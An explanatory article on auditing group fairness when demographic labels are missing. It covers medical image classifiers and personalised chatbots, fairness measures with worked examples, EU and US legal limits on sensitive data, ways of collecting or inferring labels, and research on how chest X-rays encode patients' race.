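# Fairness without demographic data in personalised language models and medical image classifiers

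## What group fairness measures and where it needs a group label

Group fairness research in machine learning studies whether a system works equally well for different groups of people, such as women and men or older and younger patients. To test this, an auditor usually sorts people by a sensitive attribute, meaning a trait such as race, sex or age for which unequal treatment is a concern, then computes the same measure for every group and compares the results. The difference between groups is called the gap, or disparity. The sorting requires a group label for each person, which is the recorded value of the attribute. Hospitals and chat services often don't have these labels, and research on what they can still do without them is usually called "fairness without demographics".

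A medical image classifier takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each disease it covers. A higher score means the disease is more likely. Developers typically build a classifier by giving a neural network many thousands of diagnosed scans and adjusting it until the average error over all of them is low. This procedure is called ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, and it does not take groups into account. Someone then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every patient whose score is above it.

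A personalised language model is a chatbot whose answers depend on stored or inferred information about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built two versions for a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One version received a running summary of the user's earlier conversations. The other received a persona that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from an intake survey, which asked about demographics among other things. In both, the personal information was just text in the model's instructions. The sample instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise list memories about the user and direct the model to work in any that are relevant.

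Some designs also store numbers. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) describes a user profile stored both as text and as an embedding, a list of numbers by which a model represents an image, a text or a user. The method in *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) turns a user's whole history into a compact matrix of learned values. An auditor can see that a text memory mentions the user's religion, but can't learn this by reading a matrix, even if it carries the same information.

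### The measures, and one worked example

Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flagged the patient, R is the score, and G is the patient's group.

- Sensitivity in group g, also called the true positive rate, is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g): the share of sick patients in the group whom the classifier flags. The rest are false negatives.
- Specificity in group g is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of healthy patients whom the classifier leaves alone.
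- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is P(R₁ > R₀), where R₁ is the score of a randomly drawn sick patient and R₀ that of a randomly drawn healthy one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
- Demographic parity holds when P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B), so that the classifier flags the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds holds when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0. Sensitivity and specificity then both match. Equal opportunity asks for the y = 1 half only, which is equal sensitivity.
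- Worst-group performance is the minimum over g of whichever score the auditor has chosen, such as accuracy or sensitivity.

Suppose 1,000 patients all have the disease, with 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, so it finds 450 patients in A and 350 in B, and misses 50 in A and 150 in B. Its overall sensitivity is 0.80. A hospital without group labels can compute only this overall figure, which would be the same if sensitivity were 0.80 in both groups. If group B is smaller, its lower sensitivity affects the overall figure less. With 900 patients in A and 100 in B, overall sensitivity rises to 0.88, but the gap between the groups is still 20 percentage points.

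AUC can also conceal a gap because it measures ranking and uses no threshold. If a classifier ranks patients equally well within each group but gives everyone in group B lower scores, a shared threshold will miss more of B's sick patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found both high AUCs and large gaps in CheXzero, a chest X-ray model. On one test set, its AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest) and 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, as good as board-certified radiologists or better. Yet its false-negative rates differed between groups by more than the radiologists' did. On a Spanish dataset, 31 of 48 findings showed a gap of over 5 percentage points between women and men. The largest was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, though only 102 cases had that finding.

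The measures can also conflict. Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, imagine two groups of 20 people in which 40% and 20% have a disease. A perfect classifier flags eight people in the first group and four in the second, so it satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, and this violation needs no correction. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, give a toy example that satisfies demographic parity but not equal opportunity. The classifier flags men and women at the same rate but is right about 60% of the men and only 30% of the women. Equal opportunity and equalised odds are therefore usually a better fit for diagnosis. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of measure as a policy decision, because the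 trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

Equality measures share a weakness that the worked example makes plain. Lowering group A's sensitivity to 0.70 would close the gap completely and help no one, an outcome known as levelling down. Worst-group performance gives no credit for it, since the minimum stays at 0.70. It can serve as a training objective too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, state it as finding the model f that achieves

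min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | G = g],

where X is the input and ℓ is the loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ over everyone; this objective minimises it for the group with the highest average. It is no cure-all either. In their benchmark, models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have worse worst-case precision, meaning that more of their positive predictions were wrong in the class where precision was lowest.

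### Why chat resists these measures

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) note in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that demographic parity applies only where there is a classification decision. A request for a bedtime story, for example, has no Ŷ that could be right or wrong. They also note that older fairness research mostly concerned people whom a system ranks or screens, such as job applicants. Chatbot users more often write their own CVs than screen other people's, so the concern shifts to fairness towards the user.

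Personalisation is meant to give different people different answers, so a difference between groups does not prove unfairness. Eloundou and colleagues see reasons both for and against using a name when it is the only clue to a user's demographics. Names are unreliable evidence of demographics, which is a reason to ignore them, but tailoring an answer to a user's likely demographics might, in some contexts, make it more useful on average.

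Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, go further and argue that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair in the sense of the formulas above. Every probability in those formulas is defined over a population, such as the defendants in a particular jurisdiction for a tool that predicts reoffending. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because its training text is not a table of people and it serves many populations for many purposes, each with its own list of attributes that matter. Developers also cannot simply remove every sensitive attribute, because a lender may have to disregard gender while someone drafting an email about a real dispute may need to mention it, and a doctor may need to know about sex or pregnancy. The argument is conceptual, not a formal proof, and it concerns a guarantee of fairness across all uses. Developers could still measure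 one gap in one use, which is roughly what Anthis and colleagues recommend.

Researchers have replaced the formulas with several narrower measures. One is whether answer quality, such as accuracy and clarity, is equal across groups. Another is stereotyping. Eloundou and colleagues send the same prompt under different names, count how often the pair of answers follows a harmful stereotype, and subtract how often it reverses one. They subtract the reversals because a chatbot's answers vary at random, so some apparent stereotypes are accidents. They also search for features, such as simpler language, that are more common in answers to some groups than others.

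A third measure is the accuracy of the reward model, which scores answers by predicted human preference and which developers use to train or steer a chatbot. When a user prefers one of two answers, the reward model is correct if it gives that answer the higher score. Its accuracy for group g is P(r(preferred) > r(other) | G = g), where r is the score. Because each comparison has a correct decision, gaps and worst-group scores work as they do for scans. They measure how well the reward model predicts a group's preferences, not how well the chatbot's answers serve the group.

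These measures differ in whether they need anyone's group label. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) distinguishes disparities among real people, which generally require some demographic information to measure, from biases in how a system handles representations of people, such as fictional names. Swapping names in a prompt tests for the second kind of bias, so it needs no user's group label. It also misses a lot, because real users from different groups may write differently and ask about different things.

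### Where the label comes in

Developers and auditors can use group labels at four points, and each calls for labels on different people.

| Point of use | What the group label makes possible | Whose label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Giving a group more weight, or penalising a gap | People in the training data |
| Setting thresholds | A separate cut-off for each group | A labelled sample, then every new patient |
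| Choosing between models | Picking the candidate that does best for its worst-served group | People in the validation data |
| Auditing | Splitting the results by group | People in the test data, or actual users |

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most demanding use of group labels, because a clinic would have to know each patient's group when it reads the scan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to reach equal opportunity this way using an existing model's scores. In the worked example, a lower threshold for group B could raise its sensitivity to 0.90 and find 100 of the 150 missed patients, but would also cause more false alarms among B's healthy members.

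Group labels also help in choosing among the many candidate models that training produces, a use that is easier to overlook. Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing without group labels with an ideal choice made by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Choosing by accuracy on the worst-handled class reduced the shortfall to 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert. Worst-class accuracy is therefore an easy and useful substitute, but a limited one. The benchmark can define a group by attribute and class together, such as "female and sick", so a model that does badly on sick patients does badly on several groups at once, and worst-class accuracy reflects this. It cannot detect a gap between two groups of sick patients.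 For the 1,000 patients above, it would be the same 0.80.

### Ways for a label to be missing

In the simplest case, the group label is missing because nobody collected it. Ricci Lara and colleagues list two public image collections, one of skin conditions and one of retinas, with no record of sex, age, race or skin tone. Other datasets record only some of these attributes. All five chest X-ray datasets in the CheXzero audit record sex and age, but only two record race.

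Often the label exists for only some people. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the example of a credit card application with optional demographic questions. An auditor can compute a gap among those who answered, but it may not hold for the rest. People may withhold the information because they fear discrimination, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) observes of some job applicants.

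A label can also be available in training but absent in use. For example, a developer may have research records that include race, while the clinic that runs the product has no race data. The developer can still use the labels to train the model, choose between models and audit the product before release, but the clinic cannot apply a separate threshold to each group. Sometimes an organisation holds the label but is not allowed to use it, or can use it only under privacy safeguards. The obstacle is then permission, as the calculations themselves would be routine. In any of these situations, people may replace the missing label with a proxy, which is an observed variable or a model's guess, and some of the resulting labels will be wrong.

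Fairness without demographics concerns missing group labels (G), which are a separate problem from missing diagnosis labels (Y). The two are easy to confuse because machine-learning papers commonly describe training without diagnosis labels as working without labels. CheXzero's developers, for example, trained it on X-rays paired with clinical reports, without any disease annotations. The audit of CheXzero still needed each test patient's diagnosis and their sex, age or race, because sensitivity within a group depends on both Y and G.

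### Deleting the attribute

An organisation that cannot or would rather not use an attribute may leave it out of the model's input, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues dismiss this as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can work out the attribute. Kenfack and colleagues give the standard example that a postcode can stand in for race, because people of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods.

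Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if some function g recovers the attribute z from the remaining features x, then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes identical decisions without taking z as an input. They also simulated a hiring process in which women had on average 5 years of work experience and men 11. Their algorithm used gender during training to even out the hiring rates, but did not take it as an input when making decisions. It came close to parity by favouring long hair. As a result, some short-haired women lost offers that a rule based on experience alone would have given them, and some long-haired men gained offers.

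Demographic information is harder to remove from scans and conversations than from a table of job applicants, since models can often infer race from an X-ray or a user's traits from ordinary chat. Removing it from text may also destroy the meaning. Anthis and colleagues consider a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy. Without "Portugal", the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy or hints that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

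Deleting the group attribute prevents evaluators from comparing results by group, even when the model never used the attribute. If the classifier in the worked example never used the group column, it would still find 450 patients in group A and 350 in group B after the column was removed, but evaluators could no longer count them separately.

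## Why hospitals and chat services lack demographic data, and what the law permits

When an organisation lacks group labels, usually either nobody asked for the information or it did not reach the people who build and test the model.

### Medical images

A hospital normally knows a patient's sex and age, and in some countries it also asks about race or ethnicity. It keeps the answers in the registration record and stores scans in a separate archive. Scans usually use a file format called DICOM, whose header can hold the patient's name, birth date and sex alongside the scanner settings. Before sharing scans for research, hospital staff often remove most of the header or export only the image. US health privacy rules let them keep sex and race, since neither is on the list of identifiers to remove, but deleting everything is simpler. To recover a patient's race, a researcher then needs a patient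 number that appears in both systems, but de-identification tends to remove or scramble that number.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* that collecting detailed patient information also takes time and staff, and that privacy concerns limit its scope. They worked with CheXpertPlus, a chest X-ray collection with more than 80 recorded factors, and even there race data are patchier than sex or age data. Of 22,281 test images, all but 20 have a sex and an age group, but the White, Black and Asian categories in their analysis cover only 16,217. The other 6,064, over a quarter, come from patients with some other recorded race or none.

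Racial and ethnic categories also differ between countries. Brazil's census includes *parda*, meaning brown or mixed, which has no counterpart on a US form. The US government revised its categories in 2024, merging the questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and adding "Middle Eastern or North African". France tightly restricts the collection of ethnic data. A developer who pools scans from all three countries may have Brazilian and US labels that don't match and no labels for the French patients.

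Some patients decline to answer demographic questions, and others answer only at a later visit. An audit run before then covers only the patients who have already answered. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines how such delays affect assessments of disparities.

### What device makers disclose

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the US, publishes a summary of the evidence for each one. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the 692 AI devices that the agency authorised between 1995 and 2023. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites the review's findings that only 3.6% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, 0.9% reported socioeconomic status, and 77.9% gave no demographic data. Bissoto and colleagues cite its finding that fewer than 19% reported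 age.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found less reporting. Of 691 devices, 95.5% did not report the demographics of study participants, and 91.3% reported no bias assessment. The two teams probably used different criteria for what counts as reporting. Reporting on race is somewhat better for more recent devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 mentioned race or ethnicity. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), which analysed 519 FDA summaries, also found that fairness reporting was slowly rising, although overall transparency did not differ significantly by year of clearance.

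The problem also occurs outside the US. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 Japanese radiology products came with results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three came with results by scanner brand. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon ones. Scanner brand is easy to report because it is normally in the image header. Published research has similar gaps. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of ophthalmology AI studies from 2020 to 2023 reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

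A summary without demographics doesn't prove that the manufacturer had none, because it may omit material that the FDA saw. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to buy the device has no group results to read and would have to run its own test with its own labels. Later trials rarely fill the gap. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

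### Chat services

Chat services mostly don't ask users for demographic data. Opening an account takes an email address or phone number and often a name and birth date, and many users would find a question about race or religion intrusive. An ordinary service has no intake survey like the one in Akbulut and colleagues' trial.

A label may also describe the wrong person, even if whoever opened the account answered correctly, because a couple or family may share it. Many people use a language model through another company's app, so the model's developer may receive their text but no information about their account.

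Providers also deliberately limit the sensitive information their systems keep. When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in 2024, it said it was steering the model away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked it to. This protects users but gives auditors less data. Users still reveal traits in conversation, but a user who mentions her mosque while planning a wedding hasn't agreed to be included in a table of Muslim users.

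### European Union law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list in Article 9(1), reprinted in a European dentists' council paper on proposed changes (CED, 2026), covers race and ethnic origin, politics, religion and philosophical belief, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list. A hospital needs an exception to process scans and diagnoses, which are health data, and another to sort patients by ethnicity, but it needs no further exception to sort them by sex.

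The ban probably covers guesses too. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about public declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing data on sexual orientation, because readers could deduce the person's orientation from it. A model's estimate that a user is gay is a more direct deduction.

One exception is explicit consent. Another, Article 9(2)(g), covers a "substantial public interest" that has a basis in law, and the EU's AI Act supplies such a basis for finding and correcting bias. It previously did so in Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market; a deployer is an organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a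 broader Article 4a. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

| Who | Example | What Article 4a allows |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | A company selling a diagnostic image classifier | Processing that is strictly necessary for the bias checks the Act requires |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | A hospital running that classifier | Processing that is strictly necessary to find or correct certain harmful biases |
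| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | A typical chat service | The same as for the hospital |

All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
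- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition matters for chat because researchers can test a model by swapping invented names in a prompt. A provider that wants its real users' ethnicity would have to explain why such a test is not enough. The deletion rule makes it harder to monitor a model year after year, since the labels from the first audit may have been deleted before the second.

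In principle, Article 4a applies to every AI system and model. For those outside the first row of the table, it covers only bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The regulation's own example is a risk-scoring tool for public permits or licences. A chatbot that gives one ethnic group worse medical answers would plausibly qualify, but one that writes that group less interesting bedtime stories probably would not. Article 4a does not require checks for bias in systems outside the first row, so a chat service can lawfully choose not to check and leave the permission unused.

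The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had objected to parts of the European Commission's draft. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they supported the extension in principle, reasoning that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing does. But they wanted the exception kept narrow and objected mainly to the threshold. The draft had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The final text has "strictly necessary" in both places.

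The authorities also asked lawmakers to restrict use outside high-risk systems to cases where the bias could do serious enough harm. The final article names the three kinds of harm, although "a negative impact on fundamental rights" is broad. The authorities asked for examples, and the legislators gave one, the permits. They also thought the word "may" left it unclear whether companies had a duty to test for bias, and the legislators responded with the sentence that rules out such a duty. Finally, they insisted that data protection authorities should have the primary role in overseeing this processing. Article 4a doesn't mention those authorities, but it applies in addition to the GDPR, which they already enforce.

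In a separate legislative process, the Commission also proposed a new GDPR exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this exception from Article 4a, which covers the deliberate use of such data to detect and correct bias.

### United States law

The US has no federal counterpart to Article 9. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital use its own records to assess the quality of care, which can include comparing a classifier's results by race. Missing and unlinked records are therefore usually a bigger obstacle for a US hospital than any legal ban. Some states are stricter with consumer services. Colorado's privacy rules, for example, treat a company's inference about someone's race or religion as sensitive and generally require consent.

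A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act comes closest to imposing a duty to check for discrimination. Section 1557 bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule's § 92.210, listed in the Federal Register, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the rule as requiring those it covers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools.

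The duty to identify risky tools covers only those with input variables that measure race, sex or another protected trait. A classifier that takes only an X-ray has no such input, even if the network can detect the patient's race in the image, so a hospital that searches its software for a race field won't find it. The general ban on discriminating through a tool still covers the classifier.

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. According to the health department's notice of the judgment in the Federal Register (2026), the rest of the rule stands, and Section 92.210 is not on its list of affected provisions.

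Federal policy has meanwhile moved away from liability for unintended gaps. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and agencies' regulations had long applied it to "disparate impact", meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than others. The Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The health department followed in July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

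A classifier that misses illness more often in Black patients because of how it was trained is a clear example of disparate impact. Hospitals may still measure and fix such a gap, but they now have less legal reason to look for it. It is less clear how far the change applies to Section 1557, because that law borrows Title VI's prohibition but has its own regulation.

### Getting labels without guessing them

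The simplest alternative to inferring people's demographics is to ask them, with a clear purpose and a real option to refuse. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Take the 500 sick patients in group B from the worked example, of whom the classifier finds 350. Suppose 300 of them answer the survey, and the classifier found 240 of those but only 110 of the 200 who did not answer. The auditor would then measure a sensitivity of 0.80 for group B, when the true figure is 0.70. If group A's respondents are typical of their group, the measured gap between the groups would be 10 points instead of 20. This might happen if patients who distrust the hospital are less likely to answer and also come in late, with scans that are harder to read.

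A small labelled sample avoids asking everyone, and an auditor can follow up the people in it more persistently. For sensitivity, though, "small" can be misleading, because only sick patients count. With 50 sick patients from each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.15,

so a true gap of 20 points could easily show up as 5 or 35. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 460 sick patients per group. If 5% of patients have the disease and group B makes up a tenth of all patients, a random sample would need some 92,000 people to include that many from B. A hospital can avoid most of this by contacting only patients it has already diagnosed. Chat services have an easier time, since reviewers can rate any user's answers and don't have to wait for a rare diagnosis.

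Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, suggest leaving demographic data with a trusted third party. The hospital would send its predictions and diagnoses under coded patient numbers, and the third party would send back the sensitivity for each group. The third party could also help to build fairness constraints into a model during training. Patients have to trust only one specialised body, but that body becomes an attractive target for attackers, and someone still has to collect the demographic data and match the records. A hospital may also be able to work out a patient's group by requesting the same figure with and without that patient.

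European organisations face a further difficulty because Article 4a forbids access by other parties. An outside body would therefore probably need another legal ground, such as explicit consent, to collect the labels. The article leaves open whether a contractor acting only on the hospital's instructions counts as another party.

Encryption can reduce the trust required. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) had users split their sensitive attribute between a company and a regulator so that neither could read it. For example, membership of group B could be recorded as 1 and non-membership as 0, with all sums done modulo 10,007, so that the count restarts at zero when it reaches that number. A patient in group B might give the company 4,210 and the regulator 5,798. These add up to 10,008, which is 1 modulo 10,007, but each number looks random by itself. If the company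 and the regulator each add up their numbers for the 800 sick patients whom the classifier flagged and then combine their totals, they get 350, the number of those patients in group B. Doing the same for all 1,000 sick patients gives 500, and 350/500 is group B's sensitivity of 0.70.

The full method uses more elaborate protocols, which also let the company keep its model secret from the regulator. Kilbertus and colleagues used them to certify a model as fair, to train one under a fairness constraint and to verify that a decision came from the certified model. They worked with logistic regression models, which are far smaller than image networks or language models, and encrypted training of those larger models would be much harder. An audit needs only the outputs and the labels and takes far less computation. Even with encryption, people can still decline to answer demographic questions or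 answer them untruthfully without being detected.

### Inferring a trait that someone did not disclose

Inference covers people who never answered, costs little and can run on old records. Its defenders can also argue that avoiding inference to protect patients' privacy can harm them, because a classifier that misses a third of the sick patients in some minority may go unnoticed. Inference doesn't require a lasting file on anyone, since an auditor can compute a probability for each person, add the probabilities up and delete the individual values.

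People may object to an auditor guessing their traits. Inferring someone's ethnicity after they left the box blank overrides their choice not to give it. A guess about religion or sexual orientation can endanger the person if it leaks, even if the guess is wrong. Guessing also forces people into categories that the model's developers chose, which is a particular problem for people of mixed heritage and people whose gender isn't among the categories. Errors in the guessed labels can also distort the gap that the auditor wants to measure.

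Inferring people's demographics is easiest to justify for a one-off audit that can reveal unequal treatment and reports only group totals, particularly where a survey has failed and the possible harm is medical. It is much harder to justify when a service stores the guess in a user's profile and lets it shape later answers, because this can cause unequal treatment.

Group attributes can do damage in prediction even when people disclosed them willingly. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms*, compare a generic model h₀, which does not receive the attribute, with a model h that does. Let R_g(h, g) be the error for group g when its members report their group truthfully. They set two conditions:

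- R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h₀), so that disclosing the attribute does not make the group's predictions worse.
- R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h, g′) for every other group g′, so that nobody would get better predictions by claiming to belong elsewhere.

Ordinary training guarantees neither, because it can make predictions worse for one group if that improves them more elsewhere. A simple model might add one fixed adjustment for being female and another for being old. If the disease is common in older women but rare in younger ones, the adjustment for being female could improve predictions for older women and worsen them for younger women. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that violations of these conditions were common in their experiments on clinical prediction tasks. One of their remedies is to train the generic model as well and use it for any group that the attribute harms. A developer needs group labels for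 the test patients to find those groups, even if the clinic ends up running the generic model for everyone.

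## What medical images reveal about the patient

A medical scan often contains enough information to predict the patient's race, sex and age, even if the hospital leaves them out of the classifier's input. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) showed this for race, which radiologists cannot identify from a scan. Later papers usually cite the 2022 journal version, whose first author is Judy Gichoya.

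### Predicting race from a scan

The team trained standard image networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. They used about 820,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. When tested on new patients from the same collection, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. On another hospital's images, the AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98. For Asian patients, who made up only 3% of the Emory collection, the AUC on that collection dropped to 0.89.

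Classifiers could also tell Black from White patients on other kinds of scan. The AUC was 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.96 for chest CT, though the chest CT figure fell to 0.87 and 0.90 at two other hospitals. The preprint is inconsistent about mammograms, giving 0.84 in one place and 0.91 in another.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested several possible explanations. For the first three in the table, they predicted race from the suspected cause alone and did little better than chance. For the others, they removed the suspected cause from the image and found that the network could still predict race.

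| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the disease labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Denser bones | Cap the brightest pixels at 60% intensity | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| A marker or a single body part | Blank out one ninth of the image | 0.90 to 0.91 |
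| Fine detail | Shrink the image to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |

Researchers filtered out the coarse structure of an X-ray until radiologists could not tell that it was an X-ray, and the network still predicted the patient's race well. The researchers never identified the feature responsible.

Later research partly explains how networks can predict race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites work that predicted race from a count of the pixels at each brightness level, with no information about shapes. It also cites evidence that it matters a great deal whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals often choose this view according to how ill the patient is, so a network may partly be detecting how the patient was treated. For MRI scans of the heart, *An investigation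 into the causes of race bias* traced most of the racial information to sources outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts.

Banerjee and colleagues worry less about a classifier's ability to predict race than about oversight. If a classifier used race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist checking its results against the same scans would not be able to tell.

### Encoding race is not the same as using it

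A network trained to predict race will naturally look for it. To find out whether a disease classifier picks up race as well, researchers use a test with four steps:

1. Train a network to detect disease, without any demographic data.
2. Remove its final layer and freeze the rest, which now turns each scan into an embedding. In DenseNet-121, a common design, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. Train a new final layer to predict race, sex or age from the embeddings.
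4. Measure its AUC on new patients. If it is clearly above 0.5, the embedding is said to encode the attribute.

Banerjee and colleagues used a disease classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR and got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They took this as a sign that such classifiers are likely to use race in their decisions.

Chest X-rays contain racial information, and much of it survives almost any processing, so finding it in a disease classifier's embeddings doesn't show that learning to diagnose put it there. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. On CheXpert, their disease classifier's embeddings identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, as did those of a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. A network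 with random weights reached 0.67. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports similar results for a newer network built for general images, DINOv2, whose embeddings gave AUCs of 0.98 for sex and 0.76 for race on CheXpert.

An embedding can encode an attribute that the classifier's final layer doesn't use. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The disease score is z₁ + z₂, while z₁ − z₂ reveals the patient's race. If the sum and the difference vary independently, race has no effect on the disease score, but a new final layer could still predict race perfectly from the same embedding. Predicting race successfully therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses it, although failing to predict it is good evidence that the classifier does not. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) makes the same point about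 tissue slides and adds that a performance gap doesn't prove that a classifier uses an attribute either.

Glocker and colleagues proposed three further checks. One of them, test-set resampling, shows whether a performance gap between groups comes from other differences between those groups. In CheXpert, for example, Black patients are on average 5 to 8 years younger than the others, and fewer of their scans show a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. The team resampled the test patients, using some more than once, so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. They used the same decision threshold for all patients.

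| What the classifier did | Dataset | Black / White patients, original test set | Black / White patients, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reported "no finding" | CheXpert | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Wrongly reported "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| Detected a pleural effusion | CheXpert | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |
| Detected a pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |

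After resampling, the "no finding" gap disappeared on CheXpert and nearly disappeared on MIMIC-CXR, while the gaps for pleural effusion remained. Resampling only helps explain a gap, and it needs group labels. At the original threshold, Black patients at Stanford with abnormal scans would still get a false all-clear more often, whether the cause is their age or their race.

The second check is multitask learning, in which one network learns to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, adding it should improve the predictions, but the AUC for "no finding" on CheXpert fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. The ordinary classifier's embeddings also predicted race less well than the multitask network did, with an average AUC about 0.17 lower. This suggests that adding race made little difference for some reason other than the ordinary classifier having already learned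 it.

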